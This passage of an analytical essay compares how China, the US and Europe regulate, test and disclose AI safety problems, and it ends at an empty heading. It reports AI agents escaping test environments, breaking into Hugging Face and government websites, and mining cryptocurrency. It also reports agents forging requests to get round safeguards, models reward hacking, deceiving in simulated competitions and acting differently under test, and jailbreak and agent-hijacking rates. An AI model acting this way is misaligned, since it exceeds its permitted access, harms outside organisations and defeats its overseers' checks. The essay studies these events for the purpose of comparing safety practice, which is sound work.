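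New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Amendments made after the legislature first passed the act changed it considerably and brought it closer to California's law, so comparisons of state laws should use the final texts rather than early summaries. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. At the federal level, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a 2026 executive order that creates a framework for companies and the government to work together on the risks of the companies' models.

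Europe is closer to China than to California in who receives the safety results. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, developers send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They need to publish summaries only where that would help assess or reduce systemic risks. The risks they have to assess are much closer to California's, though. The code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

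South Korea's law regulates AI mainly by the field in which people use it. OhmyNews counts ten high-impact fields, such as health care, hiring and lending, and reports that companies have asked only a dozen or so times whether their systems qualify. Under separate rules, developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry, but they don't have to publish them.

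These laws set requirements for developers but are not evidence of what developers actually do. A Californian company could publish a summary too vague to be useful, and a Chinese company could tune its model to pass the questions in its own test set. Enforcement is also recent or uneven. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, South Korea promised companies at least a year without fines, and Bit Wise's lawyers found that two Chinese companies could have quite different experiences of the same procedure.

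### Government institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes test whether models can help with dangerous activities such as cyberattacks and making biological weapons. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Developers have generally given the institutes access by agreement, and the British institute has no legal power to demand a model before its release. Chinese officials can demand access to a public chatbot, but they seem to use that power mostly to check its content.

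The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing institutions, with an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. In 2025 it mainly represented China abroad. Singer and colleagues compare its structure to that of the institutes in Canada, France and India.

It is unclear whether the association has taken on any testing since then, but some of its members now have larger roles in China. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and chose the director of Shanghai AI Lab, one of those members, to chair it. One of the vice-chairs comes from another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

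CAICT also tests models, and in February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI points out, however, that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects, and that CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. A foreign researcher who wants to know what the Chinese state tests should therefore follow CAICT and TC260 more closely than the association.

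### The same test in Beijing and California

Suppose two large developers, one in Beijing and one in California, each test whether a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Both find that it gives useful help. They add safeguards, repeat the test, and find that the model now refuses nearly every request. Both then launch a chatbot.

In California, the company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and its report on the new model must summarise the assessment and result. An outside researcher could learn that the company had tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, roughly what it concluded, and whether outsiders took part. The researcher could also check whether this matched the framework. The summary might leave out the first, worrying result, and it probably wouldn't include the test questions. State officials might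 not have tried the model themselves.

In Beijing, provincial officials or their contractors would have used the model before launch. The company might have described the virus test in its self-assessment, but the registration standard doesn't clearly require the test. The researcher would see the service's name on a list of approved products, and the entry would look the same whether or not the company had run the test.

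If the Beijing company had also released the weights, the researcher could run a similar test on the model directly and check how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The Californian company might ban such tests in its terms of use. The researcher could then know more about the Chinese model's behaviour and more about the American company's decisions.

If both companies had tested for answers that endorse Taiwanese independence, only the Chinese regulator, not the Californian one, would have wanted the results. China would therefore rank ahead on that subject in a comparison of "safety tests reported to government".

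### Neglect or a division of labour

A Chinese company may publish nothing about dangerous capabilities because it hasn't looked for them. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies leave standards and supervision to the state, do what it requires, and report to it rather than to the public.

Chinese officials describe a division of labour in which the government improves rules, standards and monitoring while companies build safety into every stage of a product, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. A researcher at a state institute describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and official spot checks. The state can also enforce its rules, and Reuters notes that in 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished writing them.

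But a division of labour protects people only if someone does each job. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that regular specialist testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. The framework also gives companies the main responsibility for safety, so a company that waits for instructions isn't meeting that responsibility. A division of labour also doesn't explain silence about biological weapons well, since the registration standard sets no test for them.

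Chinese companies can also explain their safety decisions in public, at least sometimes. When Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, it gave safety as a reason. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had done so. If it was the first, most Chinese developers either hadn't delayed a release for safety or hadn't said so publicly. Both explanations can be true of the same company, which might prepare carefully for the CAC's tests and ignore everything else.

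The filings would be the best evidence. The CAC could let a few trusted researchers read old ones, or just publish how many included a test for biological misuse or loss of control. If most did, the charge of neglect would look much weaker. If hardly any did, companies might still have run such tests privately, so asking them for dated results from before a release would help.

European filings could provide a second check, because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including foreign companies. If a Chinese developer gave the AI Office detailed test results for a model that it had released in China without publishing any, its silence at home would look like a response to Chinese rules and expectations. The tests would need to predate the Chinese release, since the company might otherwise have run them only to comply with the Act.

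China's mandatory standard for agents will offer another chance to find out which companies already test for loss of control. Those that do should be able to produce results soon after the standard takes effect, including results for older models. Those that have neglected the problem would have to develop tests first, and would probably ask for more time.

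## Independent tests of models from different countries

Outsiders can often test a model even when the developer's filing about it goes only to a regulator. Anyone can download and test a model with open weights, and anyone with an account can test a closed model through its developer's service. The results don't depend on what the developer chose to publish about the model. Such tests are especially useful for China, where many developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests, as Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

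Outside tests can also correct the results that developers do publish. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and some of them weren't public. These tests measured capability, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests.

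### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that keeps the database of Chinese safety papers, also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it calls the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

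Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability benchmarks test skills such as finding errors in laboratory protocols and exploiting software flaws. The safety benchmarks measure traits such as honesty and how often a model refuses harmful questions. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

An index that combines capability and safety scores makes sense for assessing potential harm, because a model that can't give useful information about viruses can't do much damage, however readily it answers. The index is less useful for judging how careful a developer was. A strong model with good safeguards and a weak model with poor ones can get the same index, so a comparison of developers' carefulness should use only the safety scores.

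In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices. Cyber, biological and chemical risks spiked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, then fell. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, an American family. GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

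Weak safeguards were common across the whole sample. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In the year before the first report, the highest index had risen 17% to 50%, depending on the danger.

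A severalfold jump in scores that coincides with a new version of the index is hard to interpret, as is the fall in ETO's count of American papers. If an index gives extra weight to models beyond a threshold, a slight improvement can raise a model's score a lot. It is therefore safer to compare models within version 2.0 than to compare them with the older scores.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

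President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The table summarises five of its evaluations. CAISI did the last one jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Published | Chinese models | Capability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models |
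| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Political censorship only |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Not part of this evaluation |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks | Safeguards did not prevent attempted cyberattacks |

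The first evaluation had the starkest results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

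GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak added. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

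The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on an exploit-building benchmark in CAISI's report on the model and 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment two weeks later.

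All the American models compared in CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 come from OpenAI or Anthropic. These two companies have the best safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, and their models did best in Concordia's tests. CAISI calls the models "U.S. models", but a comparison that included xAI might show a smaller gap between the countries.

### Testing a model and testing a service

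Developers train a chatbot's model to refuse some requests, and this training is part of the weights that people download. Developers can also put filters and other checks around the model on their own servers. CAISI calls these system-level safeguards, and they don't come with the weights.

In its 2025 tests, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It did the same with GLM-5.2. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their system-level safeguards switched on, as they would for an ordinary customer, while the Chinese models had no system-level safeguards. CAISI says this matches what people get when they host a Chinese model themselves, and warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results.

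CAISI was therefore comparing American services with Chinese models. That comparison suits a business choosing between a paid American service and a free download, or anyone worried about criminals, who can also use the download, but it doesn't suit a customer of Z.ai's chatbot. To compare how much protection the developers built, a tester would need results for both countries' models with and without the outer layer. DeepSeek's service would probably have done better than its weights alone, because the company has a separate risk-control system.

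This only partly excuses the Chinese developers. They chose to release the weights, knowing that the external filters would not be included and that users could also remove the trained refusals. If a developer relies on filters it can't release with the model, the bare model's weakness results from the developer's own decision to release it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful check because it's an American model with open weights. If it had answered as many malicious requests as DeepSeek's model did, the average for the four American models would have been at least 23%, even if the other three had refused everything. The reported average was 8%. So if CAISI included gpt-oss in that average, the lack of a hosted service can't explain most of the gap.

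Not every American open-weight model does as well. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some results from a public tracker of AI hazards that the American start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026. On prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in content that a model processes, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%.

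Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reward hacked in more than half of their runs. In these tests, whether a model was open seems to have mattered more than its country of origin, but neither reliably predicted how often it would reward hack.

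### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, is a natural counterpart to CAISI. But it usually leaves the models' names out of its safety results, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek did better than Alibaba, or whether CAICT would agree with CAISI about either.

Companies may accept harder tests if the results are anonymous, because a failure won't embarrass them. A regulator that knows the names can still act on the results. But anonymous results can't be used to compare companies, and they give people in other countries no reason to change their minds about any particular company.

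GLM-5.2 would be a good model for CAICT to start with if it decided to name the models it tests. CAICT and CAISI could test identical weights, so any difference in their results would come from the testers. If CAICT also found that the model answered too many biology questions, CAISI's finding would be hard to dismiss as American bias.

### Where rival testers agree

Concordia and CAISI both found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more resistant to jailbreaks than Chinese models, and both found weak safeguards in biology. In Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, models from the same two American companies took the first seven places.

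Findings that go against a tester's national interest deserve extra weight. Concordia, which is based in Beijing, gave its lowest risk indices to two American model families. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to dominate, but it judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

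But the agreement isn't fully independent. Concordia relies on public benchmarks, and CAISI has used at least one of them, a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. A flaw in a shared benchmark will affect both testers' results. Private benchmarks reduce this problem and keep the questions out of training data, which is why Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses them. But outsiders can't check private questions for bias.

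Concordia and the American testers disagree about whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. Concordia found in 2025 that open and closed models had similar safety overall, except in biology. CAISI and Gray Swan found open models generally weaker. This may be partly because Concordia tested closed models from a wider range of companies, while CAISI compared Chinese open models with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

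CAISI, AISI and Gray Swan analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, including the most resistant.

### Which dangers and which language

A tester can change a country's ranking by choosing which dangers to include. CAISI's job includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in foreign AI, so it tests how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP talking points as the American models did. None of the five evaluations reports how often American models repeat the US government's talking points.

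Chinese testers give more attention to loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates a series of tests based on a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia. The first round covered deception, self-replication and collusion as well as cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. In that round, no recent frontier model crossed the framework's "red lines", the points at which developers should suspend a model's development or use. CAISI's reports on Chinese models concentrate on cyberattacks, biology, hijacking and censorship, so the two sets of tests only partly overlap.

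The language of a test can matter just as much. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A tester who used only English would have called the model fairly uncensored. Refusals of dangerous requests could also vary by language. A Chinese or American developer that trains its model on refusals mostly in its own language might look careless when the model is tested in the other language.

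Governments also decide how to present the results. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Such language gives readers reason to check which models CAISI compared and how it ran them, though it doesn't make the 94% figure wrong.

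The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report whose first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese models. The report finds that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible with any country's models. But if a good test result can't count in a model's favour, testing can only make Chinese models look worse. The committee's concern would be easier to assess if the report specified a test that could settle it.

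### Less capable models

A developer whose model can't do much harm has less reason to protect it. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently been months behind in evaluations. In July 2026 AISI put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the gap for open models was six to ten months in early 2025.

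If a Chinese model and an American model come out in the same month, the American one will usually be more dangerous without safeguards. Its developer may therefore protect it better even if both companies are equally cautious. A fairer test compares a Chinese model with the American model that had similar abilities when it came out.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matches the general ability of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By then, according to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies had already added stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Lower capability is therefore a weak justification for letting GLM-5.2 answer biology questions. It still has some weight, because a model's general ability is only a rough guide to its ability in biology, and because CAISI scored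 how detailed the answers were but not whether they were correct.

The excuse is getting weaker for cyberattacks too. In Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column from July 2026, the writer judges that Chinese open models don't yet appear capable of much damage. The joint British and American assessment that month was less reassuring. It concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. (The simulated network had no active defenders.)

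Low capability can also result from caution. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced offensive cyber abilities. A tester who adjusts for capability and ignores this gives no credit to a company that removed a dangerous ability. The companies may have been responding to the proposed ban on exporting such tools, in which case the cuts are better evidence of the government's priorities than of the companies'.

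### Access to models

Open-weight models are easier to test than closed services, which can change from week to week. Testers may therefore find more of the faults in Chinese open-weight models than in closed American ones, just because more people can look for them.

Some testers can measure the capabilities of American models more fully because the developers cooperate with them. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. A tester with access only to the public service would get lower capability scores for the same models, which would also lower the models' risk index on a platform like Concordia's.

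The non-profit METR had even better access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also drew on private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The study shows that four American companies let outsiders investigate such risks, but because it included no Chinese company, it can't show that the danger is greater in America than in China.

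The Chinese advantage in openness may also shrink. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. That makes misuse harder, but outsiders will need Alibaba's cooperation for some tests they could previously run alone.

Tests of models from any country are also limited because some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently, according to the International AI Safety Report. If more capable models are better at this, tests for loss of control could make the American models at the frontier look safer than they are.

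### From the product to its developer

A weak safeguard is direct evidence about a product but only indirect evidence about the culture of the company that built it. For example, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's reward-hacking runs, while its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%. A tester who had tried only one of these models could have drawn a very different conclusion about Google depending on which one it was.

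A weak result can have causes other than carelessness. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped build exploits, which network defenders also need to do. Z.ai might have overlooked the danger or decided that refusing would drive away legitimate users. A company can also have cautious engineers but too little money or time for safety work. If regulators mostly test for banned political content, a company may put its effort there.

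A company's response to a bad result is better evidence of its priorities. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek's jailbreaks in September 2025, well before DeepSeek released V4. When CAISI later included V4 in its safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than V4, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek had improved on its earlier models. CAISI could find out by repeating the 2025 jailbreak test on V4. A score still near 94% would mean that DeepSeek had released a new model without fixing a weakness that had been public for months. A much lower score would suggest that it had taken the problem seriously, whatever it published about it.

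## Incidents, whistleblowers and staff surveys

An accident is a harder test of a developer's priorities than a bad score from an outside tester, because managers have to decide quickly what to stop and whom to tell. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had reached outside systems without authorisation. No Chinese or European developer seems to have disclosed a similar incident, which may be because they had fewer or because they were less open about them.

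### What American companies disclosed

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the platform's systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from the week OpenAI announced the breach, says the models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR later judged that they seemed more concerned with how the test was scored.

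Hugging Face reported the breach first, without knowing whose models were behind it, and OpenAI identified them as its own the following week. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November, says the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, OpenAI's own monitoring did not detect the attack before Hugging Face did.

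OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack. It also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission is unusually direct evidence about safety culture because it shows that the company hadn't taken a precaution its own staff knew about, though it doesn't explain why.

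IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. In September, Australia announced a breach of a government health portal. If this was the same incident, the public learned of it about three months later. On 25 September, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

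Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as far back as April. On 9 October it added that its agents had tried, without instructions, to get into federal, state and local government websites. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门*, Anthropic told the White House but didn't publicly name the agencies. Four non-profits that are suing five American developers list further cases in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), including a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. (The complaint contains allegations, though it cites press reports for these incidents.)

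Meta also reported over the summer that a model had escaped a test environment and hacked an outside institution. Unlike OpenAI, neither Meta nor Google seems to have given outsiders access to its records of such a case.

The number of incidents is hard to establish. In August, a public tally called Felony Bench listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta, according to the Romanian site StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations of unexpected behaviour by its agents. California says the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

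These figures count different things. One agent can affect several organisations, and a company's search of its logs will turn up many events that prove harmless. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

### What is known about Chinese incidents

Reuters searched more than 200 documents for Chinese equivalents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It found no evidence that an agent powered by a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown (*China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals*, Business Standard).

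They did find three company disclosures. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems caught it. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards. It then tightened access controls. Z.ai was responding to users when it disabled some features of its coding assistant, which they complained was secretly uploading their code to servers overseas.

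In August an outside firm, the American security company Frontier Security, reported a fourth case, saying that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that K3 didn't try to breach other companies' websites, and that Moonshot didn't immediately comment. StartupCafe adds that the sandbox was badly configured and that the model used programming tools to get past a block on some kinds of web traffic.

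Whether this contradicts the Reuters review depends on what counts as an escape. It is also weak evidence about Moonshot, because the company publishes K3's weights and other people can run the model in a faulty sandbox without Moonshot's knowledge. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, were in OpenAI's own research environment.

Controlled experiments suggest that Chinese and American models tend to misbehave in similar ways. In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and elsewhere had agents compete for simulated customer contracts. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with an Alibaba model, 84% with a DeepSeek model and 88% with a Moonshot model. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models in the same test gave similar results.

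If American agents really have broken into more places, it is probably not because they are more inclined to cheat. They are more capable, and Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encountered such cases. American companies may also run more agents or give them freer access to the internet.

The remaining possibility is that Chinese incidents have happened and stayed private. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that nobody outside knows. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within hours, but not to the public. It isn't clear that every escape by an agent would qualify. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so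 an accident at Mistral could be reported there without becoming public.

### Why known incidents can rank countries wrongly

Reporting bias arises when the number of recorded incidents depends on willingness to report as well as on how often incidents happen. Suppose developers in country A have 10 incidents and report 8, while developers in country B have 20 and report 2. Based on reported incidents, country A would appear to have four times as many as country B, when it actually had half as many.

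If the reporting rates were known, dividing each count by its rate would correct it, so eight reports at a rate of 80% would imply 10 incidents, and two reports at 10% would imply 20. The rates are normally unknown, but an independent source of incidents can help to estimate them. For example, investigators could search the logs of companies that agents might have attacked, without looking at the developers' reports, and then check what share of the incidents they found also appears in those reports.

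| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Reported by developers | 8 | 2 |
| Found by investigators | 5 | 10 |
| Found by investigators and also reported | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated total | 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10 | 2 × 10 ÷ 1 = 20 |

In country A, the developers had reported four of the investigators' five discoveries, which implies a reporting rate of 80%. In country B, they had reported one in ten. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches.

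The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If the developers in B had reported two of the ten discoveries instead of one, B's estimated total would drop from 20 to 10, the same as A's. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent. But a large break-in is more likely to show up in a victim's logs and more likely to force the developer to report it, so the investigators will tend to overestimate the reporting rate and miss small incidents.

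Even accurate incident totals wouldn't show which country is more careful. If country A's developers had 10 incidents in one million hours of running agents and country B's had 20 in four million, B would have twice as many incidents but half the rate. A fair comparison needs the amount of agent activity, a shared definition of an incident, and some measure of severity. No country publishes all of these for its AI developers.

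The American figures are incomplete too. According to KPBS, OpenAI reported 80 cases to California, more than it had told the public about and more than outside researchers had found. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

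California also built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wants more answers. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to say less. Legal pressure can therefore change how many incidents the public hears about without changing how many occur, though that isn't a reason to let a developer off after a serious accident. Aviation regulators deal with the risk of underreporting by giving some protection to people who report their own mistakes.

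If the California case reaches trial, OpenAI may have to produce internal messages about what managers knew and when. Attorney General Bonta has already blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but no court has ruled on the claim. Whatever emerges will make OpenAI's culture far more visible than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, and some readers will take this as evidence that American companies are worse.

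### Staff who speak out

Employees can report things that no document or product test would reveal, such as which warnings managers ignored. When Jan Leike resigned as co-head of a safety team at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a claim few outsiders could have made with authority.

The most recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such testimony is to assess. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and that colleagues are now more afraid to talk. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual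 property.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the investigation found more than the researchers had acknowledged in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement gives no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company could use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to punish dissent, but an employee who broke such a rule could also sincerely believe they were fired for dissenting.

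Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but that hasn't happened so far. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to its internal systems, including experimental models and training data. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

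Other staff have raised concerns without going public. Five people told Reuters that employees' warnings about weak internal security had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The warnings concerned overly broad access to internal documents and poor checks on software tools. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. In August it moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work, according to one source. A good reporting system should bring such warnings to the top, as evidently happened here, but it isn't clear how much the company did about them before the summer's accidents.

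At other American companies, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its deal with the Pentagon. Reuters found no comparable whistleblowers at Chinese companies.

Published whistleblowing policies are easier to compare than people's willingness to use them. The Future of Life Institute has three indicators for whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. In July 2026 it found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai and also told Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a policy. It considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise a former employer.

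OpenAI used such agreements until 2024. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. After Vox published the terms in May of that year, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from the obligation. Former employees' earlier silence was therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

The law protects whistleblowers unevenly. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff in safety roles who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act about a catastrophic danger. Staff who post on social media or talk to METR don't get the same protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now applies to breaches of the AI Act, also covers disclosure to the public in some circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act on a report.

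Chinese policy also encourages people to report on their employers, but to the state. In 2019 the State Council called for a system to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or hidden dangers. Going public is much riskier. When the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new illness at the end of 2019, the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death. An engineer at an American AI company who spoke to a foreign journalist would mainly risk a job, shares and a lawsuit, while an engineer at a Chinese company would also have to consider China's broad laws on state secrets.

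A series of American resignations shows that some American employees have strong views on safety and expect to cope with the consequences of stating them. It can't show that American companies are unusually reckless, nor can the absence of Chinese whistleblowers show that Chinese staff are content.

### Safety teams

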